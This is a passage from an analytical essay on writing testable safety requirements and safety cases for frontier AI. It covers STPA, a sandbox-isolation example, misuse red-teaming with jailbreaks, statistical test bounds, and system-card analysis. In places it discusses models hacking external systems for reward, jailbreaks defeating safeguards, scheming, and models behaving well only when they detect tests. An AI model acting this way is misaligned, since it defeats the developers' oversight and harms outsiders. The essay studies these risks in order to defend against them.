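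Mylius also records which hazards each unsafe control action could cause, and which losses follow from each hazard. He outlines how a developer could use the same links to structure a safety case. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in some context. The developer supports it with claims that it has prevented each loss, then each hazard, and so on down to evidence for individual safeguards. When the system changes, or an incident disproves an assumption, the developer can follow the links to the parts of the safety case that need revising. The developer can also use the links to check that every listed scenario has been dealt with, but not to find scenarios the analysis missed.

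His demonstration has several limits, most of which he acknowledges. He chose the four unsafe control actions for variety, not importance. He worked from a published description, without a developer's knowledge of a real system. Nobody analysed the same deployment by another method, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to STPA, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His main hazard also names the agent, although the handbook advises against naming components. That wording suits a study of untrustworthy AI, but it leaves out other ways the company could lose the same data, such as through a careless employee.

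The analysis also does not include detailed requirements. Mylius states the top-level constraint, that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders, and says that the loss scenarios should inform further safety requirements, but he does not write those requirements, name owners or set acceptance criteria. He recommends that a developer first run a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat model, and record the cost and the number of new scenarios found. When he wrote, developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

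### A worked example: keeping training workloads off the internet

The following illustrative example uses the method to derive requirements and assign them owners and tests. The job titles and numbers are made up, and the requirements are not OpenAI's actual isolation requirements. A developer is training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the results of its actions. The model writes code, and the developer's machines run it in jobs called workloads.

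**Loss:** an outside organisation is harmed by a model in training.

The hazard is that a workload running model-written code can reach the live internet. Most such connections would harm nobody, but in the worst case the code finds a poorly defended system, and breaking into it helps the model earn its reward. The developer controls its own network but not other organisations' defences, so the analysis treats the connection itself as the hazard, whether or not an attack follows.

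**Constraints:** there are two.

- **SR-1:** No workload running model-written code can reach the live internet.
- **SR-2:** If a workload reaches the internet or tries to, the developer must detect this and stop the workload.

Here "reach" means exchanging any data with a machine outside the developer's network, directly or through another service.

The control structure has five controllers above the workload.

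| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head of training infrastructure | Approve network changes and restarts | Test results; incident reports |
| On-call team | Stop a workload | Alerts; a list of running workloads |
| Run launcher, the software that starts workloads | Start, refuse or stop a workload | A recent test of whether the machines are isolated |
| Network | Pass or block traffic | The source and destination of each connection |
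| Sandbox, a restricted environment in which the code runs | Allow or deny what the code asks for | Each request the code makes |

A full analysis would apply the four questions to every command. The next table does so for two of them.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Launcher starts a workload | On-call team stops a workload |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No hazard, though research is delayed | The team leaves a workload running after an alert |
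| Given, but unsafe | The launcher uses machines that have a route to the internet | The team stops the wrong workload and closes the alert |
| Wrong time | The launcher starts before the isolation test has finished | The team first waits for the research lead to agree |
| Wrong duration | The launcher lets a workload continue after a network change | The team allows a restart before anyone has found the fault |

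Two loss scenarios show where the detailed requirements come from. In the first, a network engineer opens a route to the internet from some isolated machines for another project. The launcher still lists those machines as isolated, so it starts a workload there. No equipment has failed, and the engineer had a good reason for the change. The launcher therefore needs to run a fresh isolation test rather than rely on a list that may be out of date. In the second scenario, an alert arrives at three in the morning. The on-call engineer isn't sure whether she may stop an expensive run, so she telephones the research lead, who is asleep. The on-call engineer therefore needs the authority to stop the run herself.

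The team can now write the derived requirements.

| Component | Derived requirement | Owner (by name) | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (SR-1) | The sandbox shall refuse model-written code every network connection except to internal services on an approved list. | Lead sandbox engineer | On a separate test network with no other blocking, a program tries 1,000 unapproved connections from each sandbox version. None opens. |
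| Network (SR-1, SR-2) | The network shall block all traffic from training machines to the internet, whatever the sandbox does, and alert the on-call team to each attempt within one minute. | Lead network security engineer | Testers send traffic from every group of training machines with the sandbox switched off and no model-written code running. Nothing reaches the testers' outside server, and every attempt produces an alert in time. |
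| Run launcher (SR-1) | The launcher shall start a workload only if its machines have passed an isolation test in the past hour. It shall repeat the test hourly and after any network change, and stop the workload if a test fails. | Lead engineer for the training platform | Testers submit 100 jobs with a failed, missing or expired test and 100 with a valid one. The launcher refuses all of the first group and starts all of the second. In 50 further trials, a test fails during a job, and the launcher stops the job within one minute. |
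| On-call team (SR-2) | The on-call engineer shall stop the workload within 15 minutes of an alert, without asking the research team, and keep it stopped until the head of training infrastructure approves a restart. | Head of incident response | In 12 unannounced drills, including nights and weekends, the engineer stops the right test workload in time. |

The head of training infrastructure owns SR-1 and SR-2. The approver is the head of safety, who is not responsible for the training schedule.

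The sandbox and the network both block connections, so either should be enough if the other fails. But Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers in charge of the same process may each rely on the other, leaving neither clearly responsible. The acceptance tests therefore check each barrier alone, because with both in place, a working network block could hide a sandbox that did nothing.

The requirements also conflict with other things the developer wants. Model-written code often needs software packages that people normally download from the internet. If SR-1 simply forbids these downloads, researchers will soon ask for waivers. A sensible solution is to keep a reviewed, read-only copy of the packages inside the network and put it on the approved list. That copy is a new component, so it needs its own requirement and owner. Under the on-call rule, false alarms will sometimes stop expensive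 runs. The head of safety should settle this conflict before the run begins, because the on-call engineer cannot settle it in the middle of the night.

Fifteen minutes may be too long. If harmful code could do its damage in seconds, a person would be too slow, and the developer would have to assign the emergency stop to the network or launcher. The on-call team would then investigate and control the restart. The developer would need validation to find this mistake and statistical testing to rule out a sizeable failure rate, because twelve successful drills would do neither.

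### Deciding in advance which goal gives way

Goal-oriented requirements engineering starts from what people want to achieve, whereas STPA starts from what they want to avoid. Its users break a main goal into smaller ones, assign each to a person or a piece of software, look for obstacles, and choose ways to resolve them. This makes some conflicts easier to see. For example, stopping a training run after an alert is an obstacle to the goal of finishing the run, but a list of hazards does not include that goal.

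*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses this approach to specify when an AI agent should carry on, reconsider or hand over to a human. Its main example is a system that looks after elderly people. The system's goals are to monitor the resident, keep the resident's trust and complete its task. The obstacles are a sensor that fails without warning and a resident who loses trust. Engineers define eight responses in advance, from quietly watching to calling the emergency services.

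The agent chooses among them with the help of two signals. "Surprise" is a flag that goes up when something happens outside all the outcomes in the engineers' model. "Regret" concerns whether another available action would have been safer, and the agent estimates it with a score, D:

D = min(1, P × S / T)

P grows with the number of recent prompts, n, as 0.1 × e^(0.15n). S combines slow responses, refusals and abandoned interactions. T is the resident's remaining trust, which starts at 1 and falls as the agent acts. Suppose a resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected five, and S comes to 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, D is 0.135 × 1.58 / 0.8, or about 0.27, and the agent continues as normal. After five prompts, with T at 0.6, D is about 0.56. If D reaches 0.6, the agent must interrupt what it is doing or switch to a fail-safe mode. At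 a higher critical threshold, 0.8 in some of the simulations, it hands over to a human.

The score mostly measures friction with the user, which is a doubtful indicator of danger because an irritated resident can be safe and a contented one can still take the wrong pill.

Almohammadi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each. None ended in a silent failure with their mechanism, compared with 96 percent with a version that reacted only to surprise. Their mechanism first intervened after 4.1 steps on average, compared with 72 for the other version. But the failure comparison used a scenario in which the surprise sensor had frozen, so the surprise-only version was almost bound to fail. The simulated data also came from the same assumptions about user behaviour as the mechanism, and the researchers present the results only as evidence that the idea is feasible.

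They also applied the mechanism to existing records of seven AI models in AgentHarm, a benchmark of 208 scenarios that present harmful requests as ordinary tasks for an agent. Only two models improved meaningfully. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from blocking 84.1 percent of the scenarios to 90.9 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B from 95.5 to 100 percent. The other five had originally refused less than 7 percent, and changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers measured those five with a cruder keyword search that understates refusals. For the Claude test, they also gave the mechanism a severity weight for each category of harm, whereas an agent in use would have to recognise the category itself. They conclude that the mechanism can strengthen a model's safety training but cannot replace it.

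The more useful contribution is to settle conflicts between goals before the system runs. At moderate risk, the agent weakens its task goal, and at critical risk it drops the task and calls a human. An AI developer could likewise decide before a training run which alerts justify slowing it and which justify ending it.

Almohammadi and colleagues have requirements engineers set the thresholds, but they don't say who approves a threshold or who may change it later. Anyone who can change a threshold can undo a requirement without changing its wording. When the researchers raised the ordinary threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 in simulation, two of their five formal safety properties failed in nearly every run.

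### Checking that responsible people can do their jobs

When people cannot influence or understand the thing they answer for, philosophers and engineers call it a responsibility gap. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, propose a way to find such gaps and write requirements that close them. It has four steps:

1. Describe how often people can intervene in the system, how much of its reasoning they can see, and anything else that matters, such as the sensitivity of the work.
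2. Describe each person's role, including their authority and how they deal with the system.
3. Compare each role with the system, looking for people who carry responsibility without enough control or information.
4. Turn each gap into goals, obstacles and finally requirements for the software and the people.

One example is a law firm that uses AI to review contracts. A paralegal approves the suggested changes, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The software works mostly alone and shows little of its reasoning. This creates an "accountability gap" for the paralegal, who cannot properly check the suggestions they formally approve. The senior lawyer has an "ownership gap", because several people share responsibility and none clearly takes it.

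The main goal is for people to approve revisions based on traceable evidence, and the obstacle is that the software may not supply any. Mao and colleagues therefore require the software to show sources, confidence levels and short explanations, and to keep detailed logs. The paralegal must check that each change has adequate evidence, and the senior lawyer must periodically audit the logs. It is sensible to pair human duties with software requirements, because this prevents a firm from making the paralegal responsible for evidence that the software doesn't supply. But "adequate" and "periodically" would need much more precise definitions before anyone could test these requirements.

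To evaluate the method, Mao and colleagues asked 24 people, including 17 computer science students, to analyse two imaginary medical AI systems. Each participant used ordinary goal-oriented analysis on one system and the new method on the other. Two experts then scored the resulting documents from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Quality of the documents | Ordinary method | New method |
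|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps and requirements visible in the document | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceability of the reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The new method took about a minute and a half longer on average. Participants preferred it, but according to the published procedure everyone used it second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Mao and colleagues have not tested the method on real projects. They accept that it does not deal with how organisations behave, and a company that documents its responsibilities well can still make the human reviewer a scapegoat.

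In the internet example, this kind of check would cover each owner's powers. The head of incident response needs alerts from a network that someone else runs, and software that can stop a workload. The lead network security engineer needs a veto over new routes. Without these powers and tools, both owners would be as powerless as the shuttle's tank project.

### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

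The experts' scores for completeness hardly changed, which suggests that a more structured method can make an analysis much tidier without making it more complete. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where capabilities emerge during training and nobody can list all the hazards beforehand. Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development is too strong if it means that a team can foresee everything.

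Requirements that limit access or give people the power to stop something are good ones to write early, because many hazards do not depend on the details of a capability. SR-1 applies whether a model writes clumsy scripts or hacks better than any human, and the team does not have to predict which outside organisation the model might attack, or why. Likewise, the team does not need to know what an alert will be about to find that the on-call engineer lacks authority.

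Capabilities still matter in the later stages, as assumptions behind the requirements. The sandbox requirement works only if the sandbox can contain whatever code the model writes, which may not be true for a more capable model. The developer should write this assumption next to the requirement, along with the test that supports it. Mylius suggests using capability test results in the analysis this way.

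Other gaps are harder to fill. If nobody lists a loss, the team derives no requirements to prevent it. Analysts can also fail to anticipate the conditions in which the system will operate. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the device disabled them, and nobody could drive them away at the other end. No part of any car had failed. An analyst who had never taken a car on a ferry could have followed every step of STPA and missed the problem.

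A control structure also leaves out most physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread, so it would not have shown what lay near the Nimrod's hot-air duct. And because STPA is qualitative, it gives no probabilities to help a developer divide its effort among dozens of scenarios. Mylius replies that there is little data for calculating the probabilities of rare and severe AI risks. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but it leaves the developer to rank scenarios mainly by the losses they could cause.

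Since the first list will be incomplete, the developer has to decide what will make it look again. Almohammadi and colleagues use repeated surprises as a trigger: when events keep falling outside the model, engineers return to it and add the new obstacle. Mylius would update the analysis after a change to the system or its setting, or after an incident that disproves an assumption. For the internet example, the written triggers could be:

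- a workload tries to reach the internet, even if the network blocks it;
- someone gives the model a new tool or proposes a new network route;
- a capability test contradicts an assumption behind one of the requirements;
- an owner asks for a waiver, or a drill fails.

The head of training infrastructure would have to reopen the analysis within a fixed time, say two working days. The blocked attempt means that code got past the sandbox, leaving one barrier where the design called for two. People would be more tempted to ignore this trigger than any other, because the safeguard worked.

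The training run may still be going while the analysis is being revised. The head of safety has to decide each time whether to let the run continue, because it will continue by default if no one is required to decide.

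## Turning requirements into testable claims in two published safety cases

Whoever decides whether a training run may continue, or whether a model is ready for release, needs to know in advance which results would count against going ahead. "The model shall not help people build weapons" is too vague for this because it doesn't specify which people, how much help, or who will measure it. Two groups of researchers have published example safety cases that address such questions for frontier AI, although neither describes a real product. One covers the misuse of an AI assistant and follows a single risk from a threshold to a rule for restricting access. The other, from the University of York, covers a model's whole life.

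### Stating what the safeguards must do

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) gives developers a process for checking misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. It has five steps:

1. **State the requirements** that the safeguards must satisfy.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** Some stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour, some keep people out altogether, and some maintain the others over time.
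3. **Gather evidence**, for example from red-teaming or automated attacks, and use third parties to collect it or assess it.
4. **Plan regular reassessments**, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient**, and write down why.

The institute's example starts from a usage policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The institute turns this into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks. This moves the duty from the user to the developer, whose safeguards can then be tested against the requirement. The institute also advises developers to specify which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

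This is still only a first draft of a requirement. No safeguard stops everyone forever, so an unqualified "must prevent" is false once one expert gets through. Requirements drawn from company policies and safety frameworks will also miss any hazard those documents leave out. The five steps don't include naming an owner or an approver. The developer judges whether its own evidence is good enough, although the institute sees value in having outsiders critique the justification.

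### From a threshold to a decision

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the process for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The top claim of the safety case is that the assistant does not increase risk above some threshold T through a given class of routes to harm.

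T is an amount of expected harm per year, and the paper gives no value for it. Leaving it out is reasonable in an example, but a real developer would have to choose the value before the test and have someone approve it.

To test the safeguards, the developer assembles a representative set of the harmful requests a novice would need to make, and hides it from the team building the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. Some members are contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards, who receive a wage plus a bonus for success. Others are members of the public, who are paid only if they succeed. None should own shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass.

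The red team can phrase requests in any way, start with the easiest ones, buy jailbreaks from other people, and submit an answer for grading every five minutes. Real novices would have fewer advantages, so the test should overstate the risk. The test produces a curve showing how long it takes to get a given number of answers past the safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time attackers lose when the developer bans their accounts.

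Time is also how the safeguards enter the estimate of risk. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The increase in risk, or "uplift", is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all. Experts estimate most of these quantities, partly from tests of what the unprotected assistant can do.

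The red team's curve then converts the success rate of the unprotected assistant into that of the protected one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A novice with the protected assistant makes the same progress as before, but later, and some novices will give up first.

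As an invented example, suppose there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 30 days and half lasting 60. If evading safeguards adds two days to each day's worth of requests, progress is a third as fast.

| Assistant | Success after 30 days | Success after 60 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.27 |
| Without safeguards | 3% | 6% | 0.90 |
| With safeguards | 1% | 2% | 0.30 |

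The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.63 successes a year to 0.03, so the assistant would pass if the developer had set a limit of 0.05. If a new jailbreak then halved the evasion time to one extra day, the chances of success would rise to 1.5 and 3 percent and the expected successes to 0.45. The uplift would rise to 0.18, and the assistant would fail. A new jailbreak can therefore make the claim false without any change to the model, and the developer can see this by comparing the new uplift with the limit.

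The imaginary developer has three policies for acting on that number. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The AI Security Institute's research summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes the benefit as transparent decisions about model release and access.

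Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month is an arbitrary choice and test it with a simulation. In it, a universal jailbreak, which works on every request, suddenly defeats the safeguards, and novices who are partway through their attempts speed up. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a month is fast enough. The same rule would be useless against a harm that someone could cause within days, and the researchers leave those cases for future work.

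### Where the misuse case is weak

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can make all of them conservative, erring towards overstating the risk. This is a fair way to use a rough model if the developer knows which direction is conservative.

In the example, the developer patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours. During the test it also patches after every three answered requests, because experts judge that a novice could not use more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong and an attacker could use thirty, the faster patching makes the safeguards look better than they are.

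Lower in the argument, many claims rest on expert assessment, including the claims that the requests are representative and the estimates are conservative. A reviewer could disagree with the experts but would struggle to prove them wrong. It would help to record each expert's name, reasons and estimate before the red team starts.

The evidence that the developer will correct problems within a month is weaker still, because it consists only of a policy in which the developer promises to do so. The policy gives this duty to "the developer" without naming anyone who can restrict access to a profitable product when commercial staff object. In a footnote, the researchers suggest practising the response before release. Results from such drills would be much better evidence than the policy, and would show whether anyone has the authority to act.

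### How much a clean test can support

Many AI safety requirements concern how often something goes wrong, and testers often report that it never did. The strength of this evidence depends on how many times they tested for it.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time, independently of what happened before. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

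(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim of "under 1 failure in 1,000", a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that failed more than once in 1,000 trials on average would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing them all without a failure.

In the internet isolation example, 1,000 blocked connections would support a failure rate below about 0.3 percent. Twelve successful drills would support only a rate below about 22 percent, so the on-call engineer could be missing one alert in five and still pass all twelve. The 22 percent figure comes from the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials.

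The team has to decide beforehand how many trials to run and what to do after a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 4,700 trials to support the original claim. It must not simply start again, because with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, rerunning the whole test up to ten times would give it about a 40 percent chance of getting a run with no failures to put in its safety case.

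This arithmetic also explains why high-level requirements need to be broken down. Buhl and colleagues' example of an unacceptable risk was a 10⁻⁷ or greater chance of catastrophe per year. Ruling that out by observation alone would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. But a developer can run 3,000 trials of a network block, or pay people to attack a safeguard for months, and then argue from those results to the larger claim. That argument adds uncertainty that the 3/n bound does not include.

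The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant, and the trials resemble real use. All of these assumptions can fail for frontier AI.

A set of 3,000 harmful prompts might consist of 100 basic attacks, each reworded 30 times. If all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound is about 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Real attacks are also connected because people share jailbreaks, so one discovery can turn a rare failure into one that anybody can reproduce.

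If a model keeps learning, or its developer patches the safeguards between trials, the early trials tested a system that no longer exists. Attackers adapt too, and will keep looking for a weakness that a fixed list of prompts missed. For deliberate misuse, measuring how long skilled people take to get past the safeguards is therefore more informative than counting refusals, and Clymer and colleagues were sensible to base their test on that time.

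A model that recognises tests is a harder problem. If it behaves well whenever it detects one, 3,000 clean trials are evidence only of how it behaves in tests, and running more would not change that. The misuse case addresses this by making a separate claim that the model's behaviour in tests is representative. The supporting evidence includes a judgement that AI models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement concerned the models of early 2025, so a developer would have to check it again for each new model and should make someone responsible for doing so.

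Future AI systems might also take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing, a possibility that AI Lab Watch raises in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Suppose a model takes such an action once in 100,000 tasks. It would have a 97 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without one, but over 10 million tasks it would take about 100. The claim of "under 1 in 1,000" would be true, but the requirement would be wrong because it allowed far too many failures for a harm of that size.

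### The York argument

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) approach AI from traditional safety engineering. They think that researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Most AI safety cases justify a finished model at release, whereas engineers start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the process, not because the planes didn't crash in tests.

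The misuse case is among the works they criticise. The criticism only partly fits, because the hypothetical developer's red team continues its work after release. But the argument starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities and includes no reason for training it that way, though a developer might have been able to leave some of the dangerous material out of the training data.

Their alternative uses Goal Structuring Notation, a way to diagram a safety argument. It is common in British defence, and they cite 2014 evidence that about three-quarters of military aircraft there had safety cases in this form. A "goal" is a claim that needs support, a "strategy" is the reasoning that connects smaller claims to a larger one, and a "solution" is a reference to evidence.

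The York case study covers two hazardous events. In one, a model's knowledge helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. The first four rows of the table follow the York argument for weapons knowledge, and the last two illustrate how a branch could end.

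| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. |
| Strategy | Examine each hazardous event. |
| Goal | The developer has controlled the hazard from weapons knowledge. |
| Strategy | Examine the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. |
| Goal | Filtering has removed listed categories of weapons material from the training data. |
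| Solution | Results of a search of the filtered data by people who did not build the filter. |

The notation has symbols for goals and evidence that someone still has to supply, so readers can see where an argument is unfinished. Authors can also mark where they assert confidence in a claim. This makes it harder to attach a test result directly to a sweeping conclusion. Feakins and colleagues found that problem in an earlier AI safety case, which cited test results as evidence that a system posed no risk of a novel cyber attack but gave no argument for why those particular tests justified such a broad claim.

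A neatly organized diagram can still be wrong. The claim "the developer has controlled the hazard" is no more testable than "the door shall be safe". Reviewers can judge the evidence only if someone has decided what result would be bad enough to reject the claim.

### The hazard log and the risk owner

Feakins and colleagues want the diagram to be backed by ordinary risk management records. One is a hazard log, which lists the hazards an organisation has to deal with. The organisation can use a linked tracking system to assign actions to reduce each unacceptable risk. They think AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs, because developers publish test results, articles about safety concerns and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release.

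Treating a system card as a hazard log seems generous. A log is useful because each entry stays open until somebody closes it, as the entry for the Nimrod's unclassified fire hazard should have. A system card describes a model on one date. Unless the developer also keeps a list of open hazards, a concern can disappear from the next card without anyone having resolved it.

The risk owner, or duty holder, decides whether to accept the risk that remains or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues break down the risk from weapons knowledge as an example. The developer cannot remove all the relevant material from an enormous training set, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner might then accept that, as a side effect, human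 feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

Accepting some flattery is easier than accepting a chance that the model still answers a dangerous request. The owner would have to accept both, and would need an estimate of that chance. Feakins and colleagues mention research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training that reduced scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest that the remaining scheming may be part of the risk that a developer accepts. Before accepting "under 1 percent", a risk owner should ask how often users will put the model in similar situations and whether the model could tell that it was being tested.

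The British duty holders' standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", also lets an owner stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues think this helps with extreme risks, where even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the expected harm infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive and the principle would forbid every release. A risk owner would also need a limit on the probability, which again raises the question of who sets T.

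### Why the detailed requirements are hard to write

Feakins and colleagues consider setting derived safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for safety cases for advanced AI. They say there are too few regulations and standards to derive them from, although work on standards is under way.

In industries that use safety integrity levels, engineers assess the risk, work out how much a safety function has to reduce it, and design the function to reach the corresponding level. Car makers have an international standard for this. AI developers have levels too, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which identify capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. But developers write these schemes themselves, and Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards for the hazards within each level.

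Standards would not remove the difficulty completely. Safety engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. Standards also usually record what an industry has already learned, but AI developers need requirements for models whose failures nobody has seen yet. In the meantime, they can write provisional requirements, with reasons and an expiry date, and revise them when the evidence changes.

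### Reconstructing requirements from a system card

If a developer doesn't publish its requirements, outsiders may try to infer them from what it does publish. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did this in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a paper at MoDRE 2026, a workshop on requirements engineering. They studied the roughly 60-page system card that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in August 2025.

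Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, looked for claims about what the model could or could not do, or about threats that OpenAI had reduced. They wrote down the requirement that each claim seemed to address. An expert in requirements and safety-critical systems helped them settle disagreements, merge duplicates and define vague words. They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements.

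The claims were spread unevenly across the requirements. Twenty-nine of them supported a single requirement, that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological capability. The requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair" had one supporting claim, the results of a social bias benchmark, and the card did not define fairness. The annotators found no evidence in the card for another requirement, to continue research into users' emotional dependence on the model. That requirement described an intention, which no test of GPT-5 could check.

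Khuu and colleagues then drew a diagram of the support for the chemical and biological requirement, with conclusions at the top, strategies in the middle and evidence at the bottom. It showed that OpenAI had supported the requirement differently for each kind of weapon, despite discussing both under one heading. Biology had three additional strategies about how much the model could help people, while chemistry had one threshold assessment and the safeguards that covered both. Half of the evidence for the requirement concerned safeguards, so a serious failure in them would weaken both the chemical and biological arguments.

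The method takes fairly little work, and its result gives a reviewer specific questions to ask, such as why the chemical assessment is so much thinner. The difference may be justified, because the number of claims is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, and a developer might reasonably test its most serious risk most thoroughly.

The reconstructed requirements are less convincing. At least nine of the 22 compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring it to hallucinate less or resist attacks at least as well. A model can meet such a requirement and still be dangerous if its predecessor was worse. The annotators cannot tell from the card whether OpenAI also had absolute limits or had none and only reported improvements.

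Others look like mistakes about what OpenAI wanted. One requirement reads "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a potentially dangerous capability, so probably no one there wrote a safety requirement to maximise it. The chemical and biological requirement is also odd, because half of the evidence is about safeguards, which would hardly be necessary if the model really had little capability. OpenAI's actual requirement may have been to keep dangerous help away from the wrong users, which would call for a different test.

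Khuu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation could be wrong and that one card cannot represent the industry. They suggest interviewing system card writers to see whether they agree with the requirements. Interviews could correct the wording, but much of the requirements' history would be harder to recover. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished card whether OpenAI chose a threshold before or after seeing the result, who approved it, or which alternatives the staff rejected. Working backwards from claims can find weakly supported requirements, but it will tend to miss those that the model failed or that nobody tested, because they may have left no claim in the card.

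Only two of the 22 requirements in the study clearly applied before training, and both concerned the quality or collection of data. This is consistent with the York complaint that AI safety arguments begin too late, although a system card describes a finished product and may leave out earlier work.

### Do safety cases distort judgement?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues against making safety cases the focus of what AI companies disclose. He says that asking researchers to show why a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects" because it makes them think like advocates. He prefers a public risk report that compiles the evidence about catastrophic risk at a company, whether it suggests the risk is high or low.

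Greenblatt also expects companies to write bad safety cases, and doubts that outsiders could get strong action by pointing this out. Employees might spend less time looking for evidence of danger. He does not want to abolish safety cases, however, and suggests that a developer could include one in its risk report, where others could criticise it, and should announce when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. One reader commented on the post that renaming the document would do little to make its writers more candid about extreme dangers.

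Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing a safety case done badly. Engineers have argued for years about "paper safety", and their remedy is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so that the document reflects work that would have happened anyway. Feakins and colleagues say a good safety case therefore already contains much of what Greenblatt wants from a risk report. They also point out that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected replacing safety cases with "risk cases", an idea that came from the Nimrod review.

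The York reply is right about how a safety case should work, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will write under commercial pressure. His prediction has some support from traditional industries. In a 2017 speech looking back on the Nimrod, Haddon-Cave listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military's safety cases, even though that industry had far more experience of assurance than AI developers have. Neither side compares companies that wrote safety cases with companies that wrote risk reports.

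Setting requirements in advance would reduce the problem for both safety cases and risk reports. A safety case writer who has to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 has less room for advocacy if an approver chose that number and the test beforehand. A risk report also needs a threshold, because without one a company can honestly describe an alarming result and still release the model.

Some AI safety researchers object to the comparison with engineering. Engineers understand and test the parts of an aircraft, and the main task is to keep failures rare in normal operation. With AI, the worry is often that a person will try to misuse the model, or that the model itself will act as an opponent. Knowing how often a model fails in tests does not help much if it is trying to deceive the people testing it.

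This objection is strong against simple failure rates, for the same reasons that the 3/n bound fails against a clever attacker or a test-aware model. Feakins and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that safety and security have historically been separate fields and that moving from safety cases to security cases has practical difficulties. But they argue that the comparison should be an incentive to use more of the engineering method. If nothing transfers from the safety-critical industries, their success is no reason to write AI safety cases.

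Some requirements are also useful against an opponent, such as a network block, a deadline for stopping a run and a named person with the power to enforce that deadline. But the developer has to test them with people who are trying to defeat them, as the red team in the misuse case does for human attackers. The claim that tests represent real behaviour remains much harder to support for a model that might deceive its testers.

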